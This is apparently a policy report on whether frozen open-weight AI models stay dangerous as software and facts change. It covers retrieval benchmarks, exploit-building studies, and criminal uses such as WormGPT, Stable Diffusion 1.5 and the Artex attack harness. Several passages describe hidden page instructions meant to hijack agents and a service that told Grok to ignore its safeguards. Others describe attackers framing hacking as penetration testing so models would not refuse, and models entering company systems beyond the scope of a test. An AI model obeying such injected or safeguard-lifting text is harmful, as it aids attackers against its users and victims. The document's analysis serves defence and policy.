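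*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that model performance declined smoothly over time on questions generated from daily news. Retrieval reduced the decline, but much of it remained. These questions require a model to predict events, which is harder than looking up a fact.

### Code for libraries that have changed

Software allows more exact measurements, because a test can show whether a program works. Most programs rely on *libraries*, collections of ready-made functions. New versions of a library add, rename and remove functions, or change what they do.

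Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo^2*, studied Rust, a programming language that gets a new version about every six weeks. They turned 588 changes to Rust and its libraries into programming tasks with automatic tests. Then they compared 204 tasks about changes from before every model's cutoff with 220 tasks about changes from after every model's cutoff. The models attempted each task from memory and again with a description of the relevant function. The success rates, in per cent, were:

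| Model | Old changes, from memory | Old changes, with description | New changes, from memory | New changes, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 57.4 | 71.6 | 34.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (open) | 53.9 | 67.2 | 29.1 | 36.4 |
| Average of five models | 56.1 | 70.9 | 32.5 | 41.4 |

From memory, the average fell by almost 24 points. Some of that may be because the newer tasks happened to be harder.

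*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on functions that had changed and functions that hadn't, across 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Accuracy on unchanged functions was about the same for every version, but on changing functions it fell towards the newest versions. The largest open model tested, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, averaged 80.2 points out of 100 on unchanged functions and 68.9 on changing ones. The closed GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 and 86.1. Smaller Qwen3.5 models scored lower overall but declined at almost the same rate, so a larger model doesn't seem to age more slowly.

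Small losses add up in a long program. Suppose a program calls 20 functions and each has a 3% chance of changing in any year. After three years, the chance *c* that a given function has changed is about 8.7%, and a program written from memory has only a 16% chance of containing no outdated call. If retrieval corrects a share *r* of the outdated calls, the chance that all *n* calls are right is

(1 − *c*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>

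This is 55% if retrieval corrects two thirds of the outdated calls, and 84% if it corrects nine tenths.

Real programs may age more slowly than this, because they tend to use the established parts of a library. Among the functions that Cipollone and colleagues collected from public projects, unchanged ones outnumbered changing ones by about five to one. Developers also put off updates, and in roughly 70,000 public lists of required libraries, many projects required versions well behind the latest release, some several years old. An old model's memory may fit such projects better than a new model's.

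### From query to answer

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, give the example of a histogram function that the Python library SciPy removed, telling users to call the one in another library, NumPy, instead. An old model may still write the SciPy call. Retrieval can correct it like this:

1. The model or the harness writes a query, such as "SciPy histogram current version".
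2. A search system compares the query with a collection of documents. Liang and colleagues' system converts each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the documents whose lists are closest to the query's.
3. The harness adds those documents, or a summary of them, to the model's input.
4. The model reads that the function has moved and writes the NumPy call.
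5. If the harness can run the program, it returns any error message and the model tries again.

In Liang and colleagues' test, retrieval raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on new changes from 34.0% to 46.5%. The model had solved 57.4% of the tasks about old changes from memory, so retrieval closed a little over half of that gap. (The paper's estimate is about 60%, but it relies on scores that appear to cover old and new changes together.) The system used proprietary OpenAI models to compute the embeddings and summarise the documents, so users of a frozen stock would need open replacements.

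Documents also help with functions the model already knows. With the right description, DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.6% of the tasks about old changes and 46.4% of those about new ones, a gap of 25 points, which is slightly larger than the gap without descriptions. Retrieval makes an old model better at using new software, but not as good as it is with software it learned in training.

Ashik and colleagues tested how well models follow documentation that contradicts their memory. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from after December 2023 and gave them to eleven models with earlier training cutoffs, ten of which were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. When the models received only a short note about each change, a quarter of their programs did not reflect it, and 42.6% of the rest ran. With full documentation, only 7% did not reflect the change, and 66.4% of the rest ran.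 Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their own programs raised the latter figure to about 74%.

Checking helped CodeLlama-13B particularly. When a function's inputs had changed, 42% of the model's programs ran with the short note but only 14% with the full documentation. With the checking step, 64% ran. These models are much weaker than the open models of late 2026, which probably follow documentation better.

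### Where retrieval fails

The most basic failure is that the model never searches. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks up documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, so a function change it hasn't detected won't prompt a search. The agent often chooses an older function that still works, so no error message reveals the mistake. Stating the library's version in the instructions didn't help, but describing the right function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. A harness can avoid the problem by fetching the documentation for every library a program uses, whether or not the model searches for it. The harness can't as easily fix a badly worded query, like the repeated search that never found the film producer in the HotpotQA example.

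Search results can also be out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), adding an old passage to the input often made models return to an old answer, even when they may have learned the newer one in training. This will get worse for a frozen stock, because a search in 2030 will return pages from many years and the model will have no knowledge from training to show which are current. A harness can sort pages by date, but many have no reliable date.

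Other pages are deliberately harmful. An attacker can publish false information, or hide instructions in a page that are meant to take control of any agent reading it. CAISI found that publicly available attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it thinks this model is probably more robust than other open models. People will also have years to develop new attacks against the same weights, and nobody can train the model to resist them. Agents run by criminals are just as exposed, so defenders could use such pages against them.

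New fields are harder to look up than new facts. A document about a new field may use dozens of terms that other documents explain, so the model has to find and understand those documents too. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that background knowledge matters even for small changes to a familiar language, since descriptions raised success by 15 points on old changes but only 9 on new ones. A field that didn't exist when the model was trained would probably be harder still.

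Error messages can make up for some of these failures. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, had seven open and closed models write Rust programs for recently updated libraries. A compiler, which checks a program before it runs, reported errors while the model was still writing. In most cases, this led to fewer errors and more correct programs than checking only the finished program. But a compiler can't detect when a function's behaviour changes but its name and inputs stay the same. In Liang and colleagues' study, models given a description of the function solved 38.0% of tasks about such changes, compared with 65.8% of tasks about newly approved functions.

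### Security fixes as a test

Security fixes released after a model's training cutoff are a good test of whether it can use new facts. Attackers can study a fix to find the original flaw, and the model has to do the same because the flaw isn't in its training data.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, ran this test at Anthropic on the company's closed models, with their safeguards turned off. The test used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 fixes to the core of Windows. The Windows fixes came out in January and February 2026, after every model's cutoff. The models had no internet access. They received what an attacker could have had, including the program before and after each fix, and had three attempts at each flaw. An automatic grader then tried the results on a test machine.

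For Firefox, the researchers first counted how many of the 18 flaws each model could use to crash the program. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 2, Opus 4.8 managed 11 and Mythos Preview managed 14. A working exploit must also take control of the program. Mythos Preview built eight of these in about 12 hours, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. Users typically waited 19 days after a fix was published to get the release containing it.

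Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview still triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and turned eight into exploits that gave it full control of the test machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13, but neither gained full control with any of them.

All the models received the same information about each flaw, so the large differences between them must come mainly from skill. Even if retrieval had given Opus 4.5 every one of these fixes, it would not have become as dangerous as Mythos Preview. A frozen stock's ability to exploit future flaws therefore depends more on the skill of its best models than on their training cutoff.

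An open model has since done similar work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) find in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They also work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiments on Firefox support the finding.

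In those experiments, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox version, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which ones concerned security. It then chose the flaws and built the attack without further help.

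It broke into six versions, which were all the versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The runs took 12 to 48 hours. Z.ai had released the weights in August, so the fixes were almost certainly newer than the training data.

The cost of about $1,000 per attack doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. To attack the latest versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the published fix. Mozilla repaired that flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent around another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser, and none of those attacks worked.

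Both studies used fixes that were only months newer than the models. By 2030, Firefox would have four years of changes made since GLM-5.3 was trained, including new protective features. The model could read the new source code, but the Rust results suggest it would understand unfamiliar parts less well. Testing the same weights on fixes from each later year would show how quickly performance declines.

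### Whether frozen models expire on their own

The claim that a frozen model expires by itself is strongest for attacks that rely on flaws it has memorised. These attacks stop working once owners install the fixes, and a model without access to new information can replace them only by finding flaws itself. How long the attacks keep working therefore depends on how quickly owners update. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker had a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public.

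Some targets never get patched. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* notes that many internet-connected devices have no team to update their software, and some can't receive updates at all. Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and industrial control systems, which owners may update only at fixed times. A model's knowledge from 2026 is still current for attacking a machine that runs software from 2026.

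Ageing also limits fraud that depends on current rules, such as false claims for tax refunds or benefits. The rules change often, and a model may apply an old one even with the new text in its input. The user finds out only when an official rejects the claim. Ageing limits scams much less, because the methods of persuasion stay the same and a short search can find a current pretext. It also does little to limit misuse of established science, since a laboratory method that works in 2026 will still work in 2030.

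A model's lasting hacking skill is the ability to read a program, try something and learn from the error. It can apply that skill to a new flaw as long as it can get the relevant code. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can deliver them, which would remove the attacker's head start. But the Windows results show that an update can reveal a flaw even without published source code. A government that wanted to make old models obsolete would have to keep them from getting software updates and documentation, which honest users also need.

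## Old open models in crime and abuse

Offenders have been able to download capable open models for several years, and whether they stop using old ones depends on the type of crime. Sellers of criminal chatbots have switched to newer models, while people who make abusive images kept using a 2022 generator after its successors came out. Attackers who used Artex, a hacking harness released in summer 2026, mostly ran cheap open models only months old, although stronger ones were available.

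### WormGPT and the services that took its name

In July 2023 Daniel Kelley, writing for the security company SlashNext, described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a criminal forum. Its seller claimed to have built it by training GPT-J further on material about malware. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in June 2021. Kelley asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result persuasive. ChatGPT was far more capable at the time, but its safeguards hindered such requests, and WormGPT's selling point was that it didn't refuse them.

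The underlying model was two years old, and criminals could already get Meta's stronger LLaMA models, which had been circulating since a leak in March 2023. The older model was still good enough to sell because a fraudulent email needs only fluent language and a plausible story.

WormGPT is weaker evidence about a frozen stock than it first appears. The seller's claim is the only evidence that it was based on GPT-J. If the seller did train GPT-J further, the resulting model would be part of a frozen stock only if someone had published it before the freeze. Customers could use WormGPT only through the seller, who closed the service in August 2023 and blamed the publicity, though GPT-J remained available to anyone.

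The name WormGPT stayed in use after the original service ended. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later services with that name, and neither used GPT-J. One, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open model that Mistral had released in December 2023. The other, advertised in February 2025, sent customers' requests to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. In November 2025 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described another subscription service, WormGPT 4, whose seller kept the underlying model secret.

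*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services and found that some relied on OpenAI's models and others on open models without safeguards, including a version of Llama 2. A service that runs an open model can continue for as long as its operators pay for computing, while one that resells access to a closed model stops working when the provider finds and closes the account. The security company Kaspersky found websites that advertised WormGPT only to take money or data from would-be criminals. By May 2024, Trend Micro had concluded that criminals had largely given up training their own language models and were instead getting around the safeguards of existing ones.

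A count of criminal chatbots therefore greatly overstates how many depend on open weights. Among those that do, sellers replaced GPT-J with Mixtral once the better model was free to download, which fits the obsolescence view. But restrictions would stop the supply of better open models, so the same sellers would have had no reason to replace the last good one.

### Image generators from 2022

Stable Diffusion is an open model that generates images from a user's description. It is not an agent, but it is relevant here because many offenders have kept using an old image generator even though several newer ones were available.

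Runway released version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion in October 2022. A month later Stability AI released version 2.0, having filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. Many users disliked the new version and kept the old one. In October 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told the Associated Press that people making explicit images of children overwhelmingly chose the older, unfiltered versions.

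That autumn, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. These counts cover images from any generator, so they don't show how many came from version 1.5.

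In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic abusive images. Stability AI said the accusation concerned the earlier version released by Runway (version 1.5), which was then 19 months old. Runway deleted that version from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had already uploaded copies.

The old model stayed useful to offenders for three reasons. It has only about a billion parameters, so it takes up around 2 GB at 16 bits and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Hobbyists had built thousands of add-ons for it that would not work with a differently designed successor. The official successor was also less useful to offenders because its developer had made it safer. Releasing safer models can therefore prolong the use of an old, unsafe one.

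Many of the add-ons come from further training, often on pictures of a particular person, so the images offenders make today depend partly on training that a freeze would rule out.

Offenders have also switched models when a new one could do something the old one could not. Version 1.5 was built to make still pictures, but the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Neither the IWF nor the police publish counts by model version, so the number of people still using version 1.5 for still pictures is unknown.

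### Artex, from release to removal

Artex is a harness for *penetration testing*, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find their weak points. It contains no model, so the user connects one and describes a goal in ordinary language. A team of agents then carries out the steps with little further help. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised testing. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August as the release date and reports that the developer is Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer.

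Criminals and spies were using Artex by August. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October (Vehent, 2026, *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*). Investigators identified the tool from Artex settings and session records on the attackers' own machines. The FBI says the attackers took about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean institutions.

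In October Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used Artex against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, this gave the group access to more than 2,250 of ConnectWise's customers. The text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, refers only to attempted sign-ins at those customers, so there may have been far fewer break-ins.

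Some of these intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. The FBI doesn't report how often this happened or how long a typical intrusion took. It says Artex lets people with little technical skill attack several complex targets at once.

On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with Artex and made the GitHub page unavailable. Other people had already copied the code, and modified copies, translations and archived versions kept circulating, as did a paid edition called Artex Pro. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, a report by the security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) count hundreds of modified copies and warn against treating all "Artex" activity as one campaign, since many unrelated groups use it. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*, from 12 November,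 describes attackers breaking into Amazon cloud accounts with AntiFox, a tool the article connects with these copies.

Researchers can estimate the spread because many users leave the control page of their copy open to the internet. In *ARTEX*, a report by the security company Censys, Lake (2026) found 1,465 machines with such pages, and the FBI cites more than 1,600 for early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a larger count from The Hacker News, which covers all the control pages that web crawlers saw between 1 June and 24 November. Of these 8,427 pages, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had removed the original.

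That is about 160 new pages a day in the 47 days after the removal, compared with roughly 10 a day between the July release and 8 October. Press coverage of the attacks probably caused much of the increase, and the removal did not cause it. Some of the pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers. But deleting the original did not stop new people from installing Artex.

The same happened with WizardLM 2, a model that Microsoft withdrew after a few hours, but in this case people copied a harness. A regime that restricts only models would not cover such software, and people could keep improving it for the models they already had.

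### Which models the attackers ran

Artex works with closed models such as Claude and GPT, and also with DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. On the copies of Artex that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI says this is because they are capable enough, cost little, and had no visible safeguards when the user presented the job as penetration testing.

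Attackers used these models even though GLM-5.3, an open model that is better at hacking, had been available since August and Artex can run GLM models. Vehent describes the models in these campaigns as "mid-tier" and notes that the attacks did not depend on previously unknown flaws. For this kind of crime, a model apparently only has to be cheap and good enough, not the best. A stock frozen in late 2026 would contain many such models.

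One espionage campaign gives a rough idea of how much computing an AI-assisted attack can use. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a group it calls Vapor Panda used Artex with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), which summarises CrowdStrike's findings, reports that one human operator directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone. At Doubleword's prices for GLM-5.3-Flash, a comparable open model, that input would cost $210 if none of it were cached and $42 if all of it were.

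Attackers can use an open model without needing its weights to be open. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access through its own servers, and the published accounts don't show which option most attackers used. Some evidence points to rented access. Greig reports that Amazon's investigators found groups that stole the keys customers use to pay for AI models and used them to run agents that searched for more keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of the attacks to open models or to illegal resellers of access.

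The campaigns of autumn 2026 could probably have taken place without any downloadable weights, as long as some provider tolerated or failed to notice the attackers. Open weights matter more once a provider tries to stop the attackers. If DeepSeek closed an attacker's accounts, the attacker could use the same model through another company, or rent chips and run it privately if every honest host refused. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash takes up about 276 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a single rented server with several AI chips. Vehent points out that closing accounts stops working as a defence once attackers run the model on their own machines.

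This fallback would take more effort than buying or stealing access, and some attackers would give up. Under restrictions, governments would have less control over it than over any other part of the criminal supply.

### Old weaknesses and a great deal of noise

On 24 November the NCSC published its own assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Martin (2026) summarises in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and the Artex framework received the most attention. None of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing they could not already have obtained. Good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

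In the NCSC's view, the frameworks add speed, persistence, low cost and scale. An agent searches more thoroughly than a person would and adjusts immediately when something fails. It can therefore find, within minutes, a forgotten password or an unprotected service that nobody had noticed for years. In terms of the simple model of danger, these attacks are better evidence of a rise in the number of attempts *N* than of a rise in the difficulty of the hardest thing the models can do.

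This also limits how far the case supports the growth view. Artex let people use existing weights in attacks without changing them, which is the mechanism the growth view predicts. V4.1-Flash came out only in September, so anyone running a DeepSeek Flash model with Artex in August must have used an earlier one. But nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without Artex, like those in laboratory studies of harnesses. The software may have made the models better at hacking, or mainly made them easier to use.

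The attacks also produce so much unusual traffic that defenders can easily detect them. McCarthy and Ramati describe agents that try many routes into many organisations in parallel and label their own activity as testing. The choice of model may explain part of this traffic, since DeepSeek V4 Flash needed far more commands than GPT-5.5 in Kassianik and colleagues' security puzzles.

Noise helps a defender only if someone reacts before the attack is over, and the FBI warns that Artex's speed leaves little time for that. If each attempt works 1% of the time and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the campaign succeeds at most about 9% of the time. If the defender reacts in time to only one alarm in ten, the chance that a failure ends the campaign falls to 1%, and the limit on success rises to about 50%.

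Attackers can also accept that most of their targets will notice them. If an attacker had a 2% chance of breaking into each of 200 organisations, and the outcomes were independent, they would have a 98% chance of breaking into at least one and would break into four on average.

Agents that run on old models won't necessarily stay noisy. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may emphasize stealth more, and according to Trent, Vapor Panda's agents already avoided machines that ran security monitoring. A programmer could change a harness to make an agent quieter years after a freeze, although a model that needs many commands to find its way would still leave more traces than a better one.

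Artex itself may soon be out of fashion. The NCSC names five other frameworks, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, and observes that particular tools come and go. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called Artex one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, which had hit critical infrastructure, governments and law enforcement worldwide since at least October. (The agency uses "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

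The scale of the harm is harder to establish. The FBI has published no count of incidents. According to Skinner, America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has reported only that it responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. McCarthy and Ramati give firmer numbers. They report that after Wiz linked nine incidents in October, companies disclosed twenty more related incidents in about three weeks, and requests for Wiz's emergency help tripled. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and disclosures also rise when victims know what to look for, but the increase is consistent with what the British and American agencies have seen.

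### How old the models were

The age of each model when offenders used it is the most direct measure of persistence:

| Case | Model | Weights released | Misuse reported | Age | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First WormGPT | GPT-J, according to the seller | June 2021 | July 2023 | 25 months | Fraudulent emails without refusals |
| Later service called WormGPT | Mixtral | December 2023 | October 2024 | 10 months | Answers to requests that other chatbots refuse |
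| Wisconsin prosecution | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | May 2024 | 19 months | Realistic abusive images on demand |
| Artex | Mostly DeepSeek Flash models | 2026 | From August 2026 | Months | Automated attacks on many targets |

The dates of misuse are when sellers advertised a service or when researchers or prosecutors made the misuse public, so they don't show when use began or ended. None of these cases documents an offender running a language model three years after its release, which is the situation a 2027 freeze would create by 2030. The image generator comes closest because copies remained available after Runway removed it, but its continued use in 2026 is only a reasonable guess.

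The obvious explanation for the shortage of older cases is that open language models improved so quickly between 2023 and 2026 that an offender could get a much better one for free every few months. Switching took almost no effort, especially with a harness like Artex that accepts any model. Such switching shows that newer models were more attractive, but not that the old ones had stopped working.

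A freeze would remove this reason to switch. Some offenders would use stolen accounts to reach newer closed models, as Amazon's investigators have already seen. The rest would keep using the best open model available. Old open models would then probably make up a larger share of criminal use than they do now, even if attacks using them succeeded less often because defences had improved.

Investigators also see some offenders more easily than others. They learned which models Artex users ran by examining machines that careless attackers had left exposed and attacks that victims had noticed. A skilled group that runs an old model on its own hardware leaves no customer record with an AI company and may never appear in this kind of evidence. An FBI or NCSC report can therefore establish that offenders used a certain model, but an older model's absence from these reports is weak evidence that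 nobody is using it.

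## Whether better defences make old models harmless

Better defences can make an old model nearly harmless to software that updates itself, such as a web browser. They give less protection to machines that nobody updates, and the least to targets that hardly change, such as the human body. Defences also depend on what a restriction regime covers, because a ban on training would prevent the development of the newer models that defenders expect to use.

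### The head start

The largest developers usually reach a capability first, but the cost of training a model with it then falls quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can obtain a given capability, which they call the *access effect*, and a fixed budget achieves more, which they call the *performance effect*. By the time an individual can afford to train a model with some dangerous capability, the largest developers have a better model to use for defence.

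Publishing the weights cuts this process short, because a private person can download the trained model instead of training one. Defenders then have only as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer, and thinks that efforts to deny people a fixed capability permanently will fail because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns enough soil. The time is better spent preparing, for example by helping power grid operators rework their security or by building the best models into widely used defensive software.

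For a single software flaw, the defence is ready in time if

*f* + *r* + *i* ≤ *L*

where *f* is the time defenders need to find the flaw, *r* the time to repair it, *i* the time owners take to install the repair, and *L* the lag. Firefox has met this condition for many flaws. In April 2026, its maker Mozilla shipped repairs for 271 flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. GLM-5.3, an open model that can build complete exploits by itself, came out about four months later.

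A freeze gives defenders a chance to catch up with open models, because those models no longer improve through training. It comes too late for defenders to prepare in advance for what the models can already do. But open models may not gain the capabilities that only closed models have at the start of the freeze for years.

### Repairing Firefox

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total. Mythos Preview found the 271 bugs already mentioned, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models and a third from older methods. Mythos Preview therefore found almost three quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of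 the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. One bug had been in the code for 20 years.

Mozilla had tried finding bugs with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms. Its later attempt used better models and a harness that could run tests. The harness tells the model that a certain file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. If the test doesn't trigger the bug, the harness discards the report. People then remove duplicates, judge the severity, and write and review the repair. More than 100 people contributed code in the spring.

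Mozilla started with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, and found many serious bugs with it. So defenders don't necessarily need a stronger model than the attacker's. They can also run the same model more often. Suppose a program contains *M* flaws that an old model can find, each with probability *p* in any one search. If the developer makes *N* independent searches and repairs everything they turn up, the expected number of flaws left is

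*M*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If a program has 100 flaws and each search has a 1% chance of finding any given one, a developer who makes 300 searches will miss about five. An attacker who then makes 100 searches with the same model has a 99% chance of finding at least one of those five. If the developer makes 1,000 searches instead, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 100 flaws remain. A stronger model that finds each flaw 10% of the time needs about a tenth as many searches. Newer models therefore make this work faster and cheaper, but old ones can do it too.

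In practice, some flaws are much harder to find than others, and a second open model may find flaws that the first always misses. Developers also keep adding code with new flaws. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as programmers submit it, which would catch many of the new flaws before release.

New flaws were still being found in Firefox in autumn. The version released on 27 October fixed 167, of which Mozilla rated 108 as high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against using such counts alone to measure security, because software makers don't have to give public identifiers to the flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla also used to group many of the bugs it found internally into one notice and now publishes them separately, so its recent counts look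 higher. In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more previously unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Nobody has tested how many of those an open model from 2026 could have found. That is the important number for a frozen stock, because a flaw that only a newer model can find is no danger as long as attackers have only old ones.

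Attackers can also learn from repairs where the flaws were, as the Firefox experiments with GLM-5.3 showed. Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, and it keeps the details of security bugs private until most users have updated.

Changing a program's design can protect it better than repairing flaws one at a time, because more attempts don't help against a route that the design has closed completely. Researchers had several times broken out of the browser's *sandbox*, the barrier that confines a web page's code, by tampering with shared templates in the more powerful part of the browser. Mozilla then made those templates unchangeable by default. Its 2026 records show that models tried this route many times and that the new design stopped them.

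### Repairs that nobody installs

Firefox updates itself on most computers, but owners have to update much other software themselves. Each year the telecoms company Verizon examines how organisations deal with flaws that criminals are known to exploit. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 13,000 organisations had fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. Those figures predate the surge in AI-found flaws, which has given owners far more fixes to install. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, received more than a thousand security fixes in October 2026.

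A simple model shows what this means for the head start. Let *u* be the share of owners who never install a certain repair, and let half of the others who are still exposed install it every *h* days. After *d* days, the exposed share is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>

The lag between closed and open models is typically about four months. If *u* is 30% and *h* is 43 days, about 40% of owners are still exposed after that time. After a year the share is 30%, and from then on it falls only as owners replace their machines. If they replaced a tenth of the neglected machines each year, 22% of the original targets would still be exposed after three years. *u* is an assumption, but Verizon's figures suggest that it could be higher. A longer head start helps only owners who eventually update.

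The NCSC blames this partly on cost. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" by keeping systems their makers no longer support, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws that have long had a fix available.

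A shortage of people can also delay the development of a repair. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how reports of flaws now arrive faster than staff can handle them, and cites two schemes that closed because of the backlog. One was for cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, and the other was HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people who found flaws in shared software. Mozilla could assign a hundred people to the problem, but many important programs depend on a few volunteers.

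Some weaknesses aren't flaws in a program. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems by accident, mostly through basic methods such as trying exposed passwords. Browser updates don't prevent this, and an old model can do it as well as a new one.

### Why attackers can automate more freely

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more easily than defenders. His reasoning, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, starts with the feedback a system gets on whether it has succeeded. An attacker's program either breaks in or doesn't, but a defender often can't tell whether a new protective measure has worked.

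Mistakes also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker. An attacker who fails can usually try again. A defender works on systems that people are using, so a repair that disables remote access or a firewall rule that blocks payments can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defender's response. Chismon concludes that organisations can't rely on automated defence yet and should keep improving their security by ordinary means.

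Finding flaws in one's own code is an exception, and Mozilla's success at it fits this explanation well. Its harness gets a clear signal when a test crashes the browser, and the tests run on spare copies, so a crash does no harm. The difficulties Chismon describes begin when an organisation installs the fix on a working network.

Two months later, the NCSC predicted in its annual review that "the structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems, so they can monitor and change them, and they decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The two positions are compatible if attackers benefit sooner and defenders benefit more in the end. The NCSC adds that defenders will gain this advantage only with investment and clear direction.

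A freeze on open models would favour defenders on this timescale, because the attackers' weights would stay the same during the months or years that defenders lose to caution and testing. British government teams planned Project DROMOS as a four-week test of frontier models, then expanded it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible weaknesses, some critical. The NCSC has £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents, but that phase covers only detecting and blocking attacks. Agents that repair weaknesses entirely by themselves don't exist yet, The Record reports, and the plan has no timetable for them.

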